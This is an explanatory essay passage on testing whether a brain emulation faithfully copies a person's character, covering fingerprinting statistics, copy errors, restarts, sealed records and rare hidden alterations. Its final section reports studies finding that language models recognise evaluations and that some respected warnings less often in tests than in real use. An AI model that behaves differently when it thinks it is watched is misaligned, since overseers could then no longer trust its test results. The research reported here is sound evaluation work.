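### How often identification succeeds

In *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015) applied this procedure to 126 people, each scanned in six sessions, some at rest and some during tasks. It identified the right person more than 90 per cent of the time when both scans were at rest, and between 54 and 87 per cent of the time when one or both involved a task. Guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd* gives the best result as 99 per cent.

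Identification becomes harder in larger groups, because someone else is more likely to have a similar profile, but accuracy seems to decline gradually. *Functional connectome fingerprinting: Identifying individuals and predicting cognitive function via deep learning* (2020) reports identification rates above 99 per cent when matching rest scans of 862 people, and 93 to 96 per cent when matching rest scans with task scans. Software had first refined the profiles to emphasise individual differences.

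The length of the scan matters more. Horien, Noble and colleagues (2018), in *Considering factors affecting the connectome-based identification process*, compared two groups of 216 people scanned at rest on two days, one group with little head motion and one with more:

| Minutes of scan used | Little head motion | More head motion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 53% | 42% |
| 5 | 82% | 71% |
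| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 14 | 91% | 85% |

Taking images more often did not make up for a short scan. One minute of scanning produced about 83 images and identified a quarter of the people who kept still. Horien and colleagues kept only 80 images, spread over the whole scan, and identified 83 per cent of a group nearly three times as large.

The time between scans makes little difference. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults is similar*, Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020) scanned 140 people aged 12 to 30 twice on one day and again 12 to 18 months later. Identification accuracy was similar over both intervals. *Heritability of the human connectome* reports that even children could be identified from scans more than two years apart.

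Fingerprinting also works with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, and with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. In *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation*, da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues (2021) used MEG to tell 158 people apart. According to Preti and colleagues, fMRI usually gives higher identification rates, but MEG profiles have shown stronger links with behaviour and illness. MEG may therefore reveal more about what a person is like, even though it is usually worse at identifying them.

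### Similarity to oneself and to others

An identification rate counts only hits and misses. Amico and Goñi (2018), in *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes*, proposed a measure that also reflects how clear the hits are:

I_diff = (I_self − I_others) × 100

I_self is the average correlation between two scans of the same person, and I_others is the average correlation between scans of different people. I_diff is I_self minus I_others, multiplied by 100. In the example, I_self is .57 (the average of the table's diagonal) and I_others is .45, so I_diff is 12. In real data from *The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative*, the averages were .599 and .445, which gives an I_diff of about 15.

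For a single emulation, the equivalent is its similarity to the original minus its average similarity to other people. The original's two baseline scans would show how large that difference should be. A positive difference is not enough to confirm identity, because the computer in the example matched Carla to Ben even though her difference was 4.5.

Evaluators also need to decide whether the emulation is similar enough to the person, which the identification procedure doesn't test. The procedure always selects someone, even if the right person isn't in the database. Requiring a minimum similarity would solve this, but Horien and colleagues report that Waller and colleagues found the method much less specific when they did so. This is because correlations for the same person overlap with those for different people. In the Healthy Brain Network data, their standard deviations were .083 and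 .065 respectively. If the correlations are normally distributed, a cut-off low enough to accept 95 per cent of pairs from the same person would also accept about 39 per cent of pairs from different people.

Amico and Goñi sharpened the profiles by breaking them down into patterns that recur across the group, then rebuilding each profile from only the most important patterns. This raised identification rates from 93 and 94 per cent to 97 and 98. But Preti and colleagues point out that such cleaning can use the scan that the computer is supposed to identify. Evaluators who chose how to clean the data after seeing the emulation's profile could unintentionally make it match, so they should choose the method beforehand, using scans of living people.

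### Why unreliable connections can identify a person

Measurements of single functional connections are unreliable. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019), in *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity*, pooled studies of their reliability and concluded there was room for improvement. *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* summarises the evidence on reliability as "poor-to-fair, at best". In *The YOUth cohort study*, the reliability of connections averaged .36 and ranged from −.41 to .85.

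Fingerprinting succeeds because it combines thousands of these weak measurements. Suppose that every connection has a reliability of .36 and that we subtract the average person's profile from everyone's. Two scans of the same person should then correlate at about .36, and scans of two strangers at about zero. With 100 independent connections, the closest match among 125 strangers would usually correlate at about .26 by chance, and the right person would come first roughly 85 per cent of the time. With 400, the closest stranger would correlate at only about .13, and the right person would nearly always come first. Real connections overlap, so 35,778 of them contain far less information than the same number of independent ones would, but clearly enough to identify people.

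Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections could identify a person, and that no particular connection or network was necessary. This helps with identification but is a concern for anyone looking for an introduced change, because a profile can lose any given part and still match the right person.

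For example, suppose an edit changed 3 of the 268 regions so much that their connections resembled the original's no more than a stranger's would. That would affect 798 connections, or 2.2 per cent of the profile. With the Healthy Brain Network averages, the expected correlation with the original would drop from .599 to about .596, which is far smaller than the ordinary spread of .083. As with personality profiles, identifying someone is much easier than detecting a change in her.

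Checking the connections one by one wouldn't help much. At a reliability of .36, a connection must shift by about 2.2 standard deviations to count as reliably changed. Testing all 35,778 connections at the 5 per cent level would flag about 1,800 as changed even in a perfectly faithful emulation.

### Head motion and anatomy

Noble and colleagues warn against pursuing reliability at the expense of validity. A profile could be very repeatable because of something other than brain activity, such as the shape of a person's head or its position in the scanner.

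*The confound of head position in within-session connectome fingerprinting in infants* identified 84 to 91 per cent of 44 infants by comparing two parts of the same scan session, but only 7 per cent by comparing two separate sessions. Infants' brains develop quickly, which may explain part of the drop, but an infant's head also stays in much the same position during one session. *Brainprints* identified adults from half a second of MEG data recorded in a single session, but notes that the patterns behind this may not all come from brain activity. The baseline scans should therefore be taken on different days, with the original person repositioned each time.

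Horien and colleagues' table shows that head motion mostly makes identification harder. An emulation has no physical head, so its profile would lack any trace that the original's head movements left in hers.

Anatomy is a more serious problem. According to Preti and colleagues, a person can be identified from the layout of her nerve fibres alone, and brain shape holds more information about identity than functional connectivity does, although connectivity predicts behaviour better. In *Tangent functional connectomes uncover more unique phenotypic traits* (2022), a scan of one identical twin could be used to pick out the other, in some conditions without error. Identical twins can grow up to have very different values, so much of a profile may have little to do with character.

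An emulation would inherit the anatomy of the original's brain, and might match her brain activity profile for that reason alone. Evaluators could check this by building a crude model that has the original's wiring but gives every neuron the same standard properties. If the emulation resembles her no more than the crude model does, the match shows that the builders scanned the right brain, but not that they reproduced its activity correctly.

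### Does the profile reflect character?

The stability of these profiles is a reason for doubt. Jalbrzikowski and colleagues' participants were at an age when values and personalities change comparatively fast, yet a gap of a year or more between scans hardly affected identification. If the tax lawyer had been scanned before her brother's death and again after she joined the charity, a computer would very probably have matched the two scans. It would be just as likely to match her to an emulation that had her old ranking of values.

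Horien and colleagues, who include Finn, write that identification "provides no information related to behavioral/cognitive measures". They want to use the same profiles for the separate task of predicting what people are like. Preti and colleagues cite a study in which the connections that identified people and those that predicted their behaviour lay in largely distinct brain systems.

Such predictions are weak, at least for most characteristics. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) studied how differences between people's brains relate to differences in cognition and psychiatric symptoms. Such studies need thousands of participants because the relationships are weak. A correlation of .06, for example, takes about 2,200 participants to detect 80 per cent of the time, even if researchers test only one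 connection.

Others think this is too pessimistic. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that models combining many connections can give repeatable results with far fewer people. Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) defended large samples in a reply. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, have shown that good study design also makes results more repeatable. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, have questioned how researchers estimate whether findings will replicate. *An emerging field with bright prospects*, an editorial on personality neuroscience, also argues that studies of individual differences don't always need enormous samples.

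The dispute is about how many people it takes to establish a relationship across a group. Judging one emulation requires a strong relationship, and a larger sample does not make a weak one stronger. Suppose a connectivity score has a reliability of .80 and correlates at .20 with honesty-humility. If copying lowered the emulation's honesty-humility by one standard deviation, the score would move by only 0.2 standard deviations. With one scan of the person and one of the emulation, evaluators would detect this change about 6 per cent of the time, and they would wrongly report a change in 5 per cent of unchanged emulations.

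Some characteristics are easier to predict. Amico and Goñi predicted fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) from the rest scans of 100 people. Their predictions correlated with actual scores at .61 using the original profiles and .72 using the cleaned ones. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the best of a series of models that used different numbers of connections. Even a correlation of .72 leaves a typical error of 0.69 standard deviations, so an ordinary intelligence test would be better. None of these studies measured values.

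### Scanning an emulation

An emulation has no blood, so evaluators would have to calculate the signal that an fMRI scanner would have recorded. They would use a second model to estimate how the simulated neurons' activity would have changed blood oxygen, then average the result over each brain region. An error in the second model could make a faithful emulation appear not to match the person. MEG and EEG avoid the blood-oxygen step because they record fields and voltages that neurons generate, but evaluators would still need to calculate how those spread through the head. Different instruments can also give different results for the same living person. *Demonstrating equivalence across magnetoencephalography scanner platforms using neural fingerprinting* compared two types of MEG scanner by recording the same people with both, and evaluators would need to check a simulated scanner at least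 as carefully.

*Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* contains the closest existing test. It uses Amico and Goñi's measure to compare simulated connectivity with each person's real scan. Here, I_self is the similarity between a person and their own model. These models are far simpler than an emulation, but the same score would also work for emulations.

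A simulated scan can also overstate how closely an emulation resembles the person, because it need not contain any noise. If reliability is again .36 with the average profile removed, two real scans of the lawyer would correlate at about .36, but a noise-free scan of a perfect emulation would correlate with one of her real scans at √.36, or .60. An emulation could therefore resemble her scan as closely as her own second scan does, even if its noise-free profile correlated at only .60 with her true profile. Evaluators should add realistic noise to the simulated signal before they compare it with her retest.

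A match between the emulation's brain activity and the person's may show only that the builders fitted one to the other. A wiring map omits connection strengths, and one obvious way to estimate them is to adjust them until the simulated activity resembles the living person's scans. Withholding one scan to use as a test would help little, because the person's activity profile is so stable that a model fitted to Monday's scan would probably match Tuesday's too. A harder test would use a different kind of withheld recording, such as MEG recorded while the person watched a film that the builders don't know about.

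Somebody could hide an alteration by making the emulation's profile match. If 268 regions share 86 billion neurons, each region contains about 320 million on average. The profile reflects only their combined activity, so an enormous number of different brain models would produce the same one. An editor could change how the lawyer's emulation responds to a patient's distress, run it through the simulated scanner, and adjust other connections until the profile matched again. Nobody knows how hard this would be, but the editor wouldn't need the emulation's cooperation, and the emulation wouldn't know about it.

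### What a match or mismatch would show

A match is useful evidence against gross errors, such as mixed-up data from two people or a missing bundle of fibres. Using the rates assumed earlier for a questionnaire that emulations answer afresh, a match would lower the chance of such an error from 10 to 2.3 per cent. But if 90 per cent of emulations with changed values would still match, a match would lower the chance of a change in values only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. These rates are guesses. If an editor had deliberately preserved the profile, a match would not lower the chance of a change in values at all.

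A mismatch can have causes other than damage. The baseline scan may have been too short, the simulated scanner may be wrong, or the emulation may be in an unusual state. Preti and colleagues report that people under anaesthesia become less similar to themselves and harder to tell apart, and that the psychedelic drug psilocybin makes people's profiles more distinct from one another. Neither result means that the person's values have changed. An emulation that was frightened, or running without the usual sensations from a body, might also have an unusual profile.

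Evaluators can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by repeating the comparison under different conditions. "Rest" may mean something different without a body, so they should also show the emulation a film that the original watched in the scanner. If the emulation matches her during the film but not at rest, its circumstances are a likely explanation. If it resembles no one in either condition, evaluators should check the simulated scanner first. If it consistently resembles another person more than it resembles her, the builders may have mixed up their data. A mismatch confined to a few regions could come from a local reconstruction error, so the builders should compare those regions with the original tissue images.

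## How can an error in the copy be told apart from a reaction to being emulated?

The tax lawyer's emulation might be more anxious than she was because the builders damaged something, or because it has learned that she is dead and that it runs in a data centre. Builders should repair an error, but treating a reaction as an error would mean editing somebody's mind because she was upset. Linssen and Koene want clear liability for defects that arise during an upload, which would give builders a financial reason to call every change a reaction.

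One proposal is to test the emulation directly after the upload. It would have had little time to react to losing its body, so any difference would mostly come from the copying. This works only if people react to upheaval slowly.

### How people react to upheaval

Ordinary life events change people's traits only slightly on average. *Life events and personality change* (Bühler and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 44 studies with 121,187 participants, found reliable but fairly small effects. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven large panel studies with 196,256 people. It compared people's scores around ten events, such as marriage, unemployment and widowhood, with their scores at other times, allowing for age. The statistically significant shifts in Big Five traits averaged only 0.05 standard deviations. Life satisfaction changed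 more, and was 0.47 standard deviations lower a year after a partner's death.

These shifts are also hard to predict. Haehner and colleagues based their hypotheses on the earlier meta-analysis, but overall the results did not match them. An evaluator who claims that anyone would become less open after being emulated is therefore guessing.

Permanent disability is closer to an emulation's situation and seems to have larger effects. *Does Disability Reshape Who We Are?* (Badji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Australians who became permanently disabled with people who had not, or not yet. Extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability fell by 0.23 to 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Agreeableness and openness did not clearly change. The two groups had changed in parallel before the disability began, then diverged over several years.

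These results come from a seminar presentation, and estimates of the fall in extraversion from other statistical methods range from 0.14 to 0.43 points. Some of the disabilities were mental illnesses, which partly consist of the low emotional stability that the questionnaire measures. The panel tested personality only every four years, so the gradual curve combines people tested at different times relative to onset and can't show how quickly any one of them changed.

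The nearest human equivalent to comparing a person with a copy is comparing identical twins. *Does spinal cord injury affect personality?* (2001) tested 11 pairs in which one twin had a spinal cord injury and found no significant differences in personality. With so few pairs, this is weak evidence that nothing changed. If identical twins' scores correlate at about .5, the study had a 12 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation on any one trait.

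Values may be even steadier. *Global meaning in people with spinal cord injury* (2016) reports little change in the core values and basic beliefs of the 16 people interviewed, although some aspects had become more prominent. Littooij, Dekker and colleagues (2016) also found continuity in core values after a stroke. But these people were describing the change in retrospect, and a sincere report of continuity can be wrong.

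Personality changes caused directly by brain damage seem to last longer than reactions to disability. In the small studies that *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* reviews, the share of patients with a changed personality stayed roughly level for years. In one group of 47 men, about 40 per cent still had problems of temperament and emotion after five years, and these had been stable since the first year. Their anger persisted, while their anxiety and depression rose and then declined. Some of the men may have had both lasting damage and a temporary reaction to it, and the same might be true of an emulation.

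These averages could hide large individual reactions in opposite directions. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026), a study of 623 people, found the effects of life events to be highly volatile, according to PsyPost's *How people interpret life milestones is tied to how their personalities develop*. Suppose disability lowers a trait by 0.25 standard deviations on average, but people's reactions vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.5. The trait would then fall by more than 0.9 standard deviations in about one person in ten. Nobody in these studies lost a whole body or learned of their own death, so an emulation could react more strongly than any of them.

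The original's own history may be a better guide than the averages. *Personality Prior to Disability Determines Adaptation*, a study of 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled, argues that earlier personality shapes how fast and how fully someone adapts. If the lawyer took tests before and after her brother's death, evaluators know how she responded to at least one disaster.

### A schedule of tests

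The original should take the full set of tests several times, for example a year, six months, a month and a week before the scan. Comparing the last results with the earlier ones shows whether she was in an unusual state just before being copied, which is likely if she is ill or frightened. Haehner and colleagues found that people's emotional stability was already lower two years before a partner's death. If the lawyer grew anxious in her last month, a faithful emulation should be anxious on its first day, and a later return to her usual calm would be a recovery.

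The emulation should take its first tests in surroundings that match the baseline, with the same examiner, questions and time of day. Builders could model the room where the original took her tests. It may be easier to give her some of the baseline tests through a headset or text screen like the one the emulation will use. She could also live for a few days with only that kind of contact, so that evaluators can see how she reacts to it. With her prior consent, they could give the emulation its first tests before telling it that the scan has taken place, although it might guess.

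Later tests, perhaps after one, six and twelve months of the emulation's own time, show whether a difference was there from the start or developed gradually.

Comparison people take the same tests on the same schedule but are not scanned. Evaluators subtract their average change from the emulation's:

net change = (emulation now − original's baseline) − (comparison people now − their baseline)

This comparison removes the effects of news events and gradual changes in how examiners score, as well as those of practice and ageing. The comparison group may start with different scores from the original person, but the calculation assumes that without the scan she would have changed as they did. People on a waiting list to be scanned may be the best choice, because they share her reasons for wanting it. Badji and colleagues similarly used people who were not yet disabled as their comparison group.

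A change that appears immediately suggests an error in the copy, while one that develops gradually suggests a reaction to being emulated. But the shock of waking up may affect the very first answers, and errors can also build up over time. Linssen and Koene warn that running a model for a long time with too little precision could damage it.

The emulation may also change its standard for judging itself. Schwartz, Stucky and colleagues call this a response shift when it happens after an injury (*Quality of life and adaptation in people with spinal cord injury*, 2018). An emulation that mostly meets other emulations might call itself sociable for talking to two people a week. To check for this, evaluators can ask it to rate the original as she was on the day of her last baseline test. If it rates her as less sociable than she rated herself, its standard has probably risen, although its memory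 of her could also be wrong.

### Restarting from a saved state

Operators can save an emulation's complete state and restart it from that point as often as they like. Each run begins with no memory of the others, so it gains no practice from them. Repeated runs also show how much the emulation's answers vary, provided that something differs between runs, such as the order of the questions or the random noise in the model. Otherwise, every run will give the same answers.

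Repeated runs from a single saved state can reduce measurement error only so far. Measuring a broad HEXACO trait in one session has a typical error of about 0.35 standard deviations. Suppose half of the error variance comes from the day's mood and half from momentary slips. A hundred runs from one saved state would reduce the error only to about 0.25, because they all begin in the same mood. Ten runs from each of ten states saved on different days would reduce it to about 0.08.

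The original person went through each baseline session only once and cannot be restarted, so even thousands of runs of the emulation would not make up for too little baseline data.

Restarting also allows an experiment that no human study can match. Operators could start several runs from one saved state, some in a comfortable virtual house with family visits and others with only a text screen. All the runs would share one brain model and one past, so a consistent difference between the two groups would come from their surroundings. The twin study lacked this control because identical twins have different pasts and researchers could not assign the injuries.

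The experiment shows how the emulation reacts, but not how the original would have. A damaged emulation might become cold towards its family when isolated, whereas the original would have missed them. Isolation would have triggered the change, but only because of an error in the copy. The best available check on how the original would have reacted is her behaviour during the few days she spent with the headset before the scan.

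Operators can test for some errors by changing the model and leaving the emulation's surroundings alone. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing runs of a model with different time steps or numerical precision. If a smaller time step makes the emulation noticeably more honest, its earlier dishonesty was at least partly an error, because its situation has not changed. If the time step makes no difference, there could still be an error in the scan or the wiring.

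Someone may be experiencing each of these runs. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg says that an emulation that dies and restarts from a backup loses only its memories since that backup, a "partial" death that seems less bad than an ordinary one. A hundred one-hour runs would still mean a hundred hours of experience, nearly all of it deleted, and evaluators studying the reaction to bad news would have to break the news a hundred times.

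The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski discusses how vulnerable emulated minds are to the people who run them, and Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes raises the possibility that whoever sets up a virtual environment could build in a way to reset it. A reset can also erase a refusal, because if operators delete a run that objected to further testing, the next run won't know about the objection. Evaluators should therefore record refusals, treat a refusal as binding on later runs, limit the number of runs in advance, and prefer questionnaires to distressing scenes.

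Testers should also log every run, because somebody who wants the emulation to pass could restart it until it does. If a changed emulation has a 20 per cent chance of passing each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten runs is 89 per cent.

### Sealed records

If the builders adjusted the model until it reproduced the lawyer's questionnaire answers, its match with those answers is little evidence that the copy is accurate, because the emulation might still behave unlike her everywhere else. The same applies to a match with a brain scan they fitted the model to.

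A record withheld from the builders avoids this if they can't infer its contents from what they have. A second copy of the same questionnaire would be a poor choice. Friends' descriptions and task timings are better, particularly because the emulation won't remember records the original never saw.

Evaluators can use a held-out record for an independent test only once. If they report that the emulation is too trusting and the builders correct it, the corrected version has in effect been fitted to that record. The baseline should therefore include several sealed packets, each with its own mixture of tests, so that every repaired version can be tested on an unused one.

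An organisation with no stake in the result should hold the packets. It could encrypt them and divide the key among three custodians so that any two can open a packet. One dishonest custodian then couldn't read a packet alone or block the test by losing their part of the key.

Publishing a cryptographic hash of each packet before the scan would expose later tampering. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. With a modern hash function, changing one answer in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. When the custodians open the packet, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

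If a file is short or predictable, a builder could guess its contents and check each guess against the published hash. A file that contains only "yes" or "no" would take at most two guesses. The custodians should therefore add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Even then, a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the hash was published. A custodian could have leaked the contents, or the original person could have lied in the file.

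Evaluators should also publish a hash of their test plan, including its scoring rules and tolerances, or publish the parts that don't need to be secret. Haehner and colleagues registered their plan publicly before the main analysis and listed where they later departed from it.

Independent examiners need to control both the computer and the questions, since an operator could otherwise show them a prepared copy and put a different one to work. They can hash the saved state they tested so that whoever later starts the emulation can check that it is the same one. The examiners' pay should not depend on the results, and the people who score the answers should not know whose answers they are reading.

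### Reading the pattern over time

Suppose that the lawyer had four baseline sessions and that her emulation shows these net changes on HEXACO traits, in standard deviations:

| Trait | Day 1 | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Emotionality | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Extraversion | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Agreeableness | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

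The typical error is about 0.3 on the first day, when every run starts from the same state, and about 0.2 later, when evaluators can use states from ten different days.

The emulation's honesty-humility score fell at once and stayed low, which suggests an error, but the same pattern could appear if the baseline had overstated the person's honesty-humility. Evaluators therefore repeated the first-day test with a smaller time step, and the difference from the baseline shrank from −0.9 to −0.3. An overstated baseline can't explain that improvement, so most of the fall came from using too large a time step. If the smaller time step had made no difference, the evaluators would have had to consider a scanning error or a deliberate alteration, whose effects can also appear on the first day and persist.

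Emotionality started at the baseline and rose slowly, as expected of a reaction. To check, evaluators restart the emulation from its first-day state in a house with regular visitors. After six months, emotionality has risen by only 0.2, compared with 0.7 in the first run. Gradual damage from running the model should have caused the same rise in both settings, so the emulation probably needs better living conditions rather than a repair.

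The changes in extraversion go in both directions and are at most one and a half times the typical error, so ordinary variability explains them well enough.

The agreeableness result is ambiguous. The first-day difference of −0.5 could be an error, a bad mood or immediate anger at being dead. A baseline score that happened to be too high would also lower all four figures. The further fall looks like a reaction, but agreeableness still falls to −0.6 by the sixth month in the comfortable house. Using a smaller time step makes no difference.

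Her history might help. If she was quarrelsome for a year after her brother died and then recovered, evaluators could wait another year to see whether the emulation also recovers. Recovery would suggest that the change was a reaction to being emulated. If the emulation doesn't recover, both explanations remain possible, since she might never have forgiven anyone for emulating her. The evaluators should then report the result as unresolved, and nobody should edit the emulation to make it more agreeable.

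### Who sets the tolerance

Evaluators also have to know how much change is acceptable, and nearly everyone involved has an interest in the answer. A builder would gain from a wide tolerance, and an heir who wants the original's property might prefer one too narrow for any emulation to meet. The emulation can't set the tolerance impartially either, because it has the most to lose and, if its values have changed, it would judge the change by its new values.

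The person being scanned has the best claim to decide how much change is acceptable, because the test concerns her character and she can't know before the scan which choice will favour the copy. Linssen and Koene expect people to differ in how much fidelity they want, much as they differ over diet and supplements. One person may insist on keeping her exact sense of humour, while another may care only about keeping her honesty.

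But she can't decide for everyone. The patients who rely on the lawyer's charity have a stake in its director's honesty, even if she would have tolerated a lapse. Linssen and Koene also want regulations on minimum fidelity. The law, or an organisation that employs the emulation, could set a minimum standard for a particular role, and the original could make it stricter but not looser.

The lawyer may also misjudge what being emulated is like. If she refuses to accept any rise in anxiety, a faithful copy will probably fail her test. She should set one tolerance for the first day, when differences are more likely to be errors, and another for later changes. For example, she might apply her limit of 0.3 standard deviations for a fall in honesty-humility on the first day, but allow emotionality to rise by a full standard deviation during the first year. She should also state what happens if the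 copy fails. It could reasonably lose control of the charity, but it should not be switched off, particularly when the cause is uncertain.

The limit on acceptable later changes should expire on a set date, because living people may change their priorities without anyone's permission. If the lawyer's emulation leaves the charity to study music ten years after the scan, its difference from her baseline is no longer much evidence about the quality of the copy.

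## Can any finite set of tests rule out a change that shows only in rare conditions?

Suppose the tax lawyer's emulation holds her seat on a regional health board. It votes on budgets, staffing and complaints as she would have. But when the board votes on a contract for the company that built the emulation, the emulation always sides with the company, and it sincerely believes its reasons. This is a conditional alteration, an introduced change that shows only in particular circumstances. The emulation could match her on every questionnaire, and her friends would notice nothing, because none of their conversations involves such a vote.

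An accident could have a similar effect if a missing connection mattered only in some unusual state of mind. But someone who alters an emulation on purpose has a reason to pick a rare condition, since evaluators mostly test common situations. No finite number of tests can rule out such a change. Tests can only put an upper limit on how often the change shows, and only in situations like those tested.

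### The rule of three

Suppose the emulation would act out of character in a share p of situations. If evaluators test it in N independent situations, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

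p ≈ 3 / N

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below 3 per cent.

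By the same rule, 3,000 clean trials put the emulation's failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in ten million takes about 30 million clean trials. At ten minutes each, these would take 570 years of the emulation's time. Ten thousand copies working in parallel could finish in three weeks, but only if it were considered acceptable to run a person that many times.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened should use everything else they know about it. For an emulation, that includes who built it and what they could gain from changing it. Suppose this knowledge suggests a 2 per cent chance that the emulation was altered to behave differently only under a certain condition. If that condition arises once in 1,000 situations, 3,000 trials that reveal no change lower the chance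 to 0.1 per cent. If it arises once in ten million, the same trials lower the chance only to 1.9994 per cent, so the estimate still depends almost entirely on what people thought of the builders before testing.

### Which situations the rule covers

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Suppose evaluators write ten scenarios and reword each one 300 times. If the emulation's behaviour depends on the scenario but not the wording, they have run ten independent trials rather than 3,000, and the bound is 26 per cent. Asking the emulation the same question 3,000 times, restarting it from the same saved state each time, tests only one situation.

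The bound is also an average over situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If evaluators drew the tests at random from the lawyer's diaries, the bound applies to the kinds of situations that are common there. A vote on the builder's contract might be one in ten million of her decisions and still be on next month's agenda. The emulation would then be certain to side with the company, and evaluators would have had no warning from 3,000 clean trials on other subjects.

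### The same problem in life-critical software

Engineers met this difficulty when they began to let computers fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers who ran one copy under real operating conditions would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

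Like a software fault, a conditional alteration is present from the start, and only the arrival of the input that triggers it is random. But someone who deliberately alters an emulation may also hide the change from testers, which doesn't happen with ordinary software faults, so Butler and Finelli's figures are, if anything, too optimistic for this case.

Butler and Finelli mention one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. Testing an emulation that makes only a few important decisions a year could still take much longer, because testers also have to decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program, and judging whether a vote was in character could take hours.

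Engineers have also tried having separate teams write the same program, so that one version's errors show up as disagreements with the others. Several teams could likewise build emulations from the same tissue images, and evaluators could look for situations where the emulations behave differently. This works only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Emulations from different teams could share an alteration if all the teams used the same reconstruction software.

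### No baseline for rare situations

Even if evaluators stage the right vote and the emulation backs the company that built it, they may not be able to tell whether anyone altered the emulation. Nobody ever saw the original person vote on a company that had emulated her. She might also have backed it, out of gratitude or because she thought it made the best offer. The rarer a situation is, the less likely the baseline is to contain anything comparable.

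Evaluators can partly make up for this by changing one detail at a time. In separate runs, they show the emulation each contract twice, once from its builder and once from an unknown company. If it accepts 80 per cent of the builder's offers and 30 per cent of the identical offers from the unknown company, it favours the builder. This doesn't show that the preference is new, because the original person might also have favoured a company she owed something to.

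Before the scan, evaluators could ask her to judge contracts from organisations that had done her a great service, such as a hospital that once saved her life. She could also say in her statement of values how her emulation should treat the company that built it. If she writes that it must give the company no advantage, evaluators can hold it to that standard, although her endorsement of the rule does not prove how she would have voted.

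Without a clear standard, evaluators will also miss some failures. If they recognise only half, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for 3,000 trials with no recognised failures.

### When the emulation recognises a test

If an emulation can tell tests from real life, its behaviour in tests may not show how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, and the alteration shows only when it thinks a situation is real. Then only 600 of the 3,000 trials count, and the bound rises to 0.5 per cent. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound.

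Language models already recognise many tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and records of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest. The models were asked outright, so these scores don't show how often they would check whether they were being tested if nobody asked. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in all six models it studied.

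An alteration can stay hidden in most tests even if the emulation recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose the emulation tells tests from real situations as well as the best of those models, and the alteration shows only when a situation seems more real than 95 per cent of tests do. If the apparent realism of tests and of real situations is normally distributed with the same spread in each group, the alteration would show in 5 per cent of the relevant tests and on 54 per cent of the relevant real occasions.

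Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings while doing programming work. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of comparable real ones. Yet they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Their behaviour seemed to depend heavily on what they thought the test was for. Models that guessed its purpose correctly respected the warning 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the test was still useful for comparing models,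 because those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

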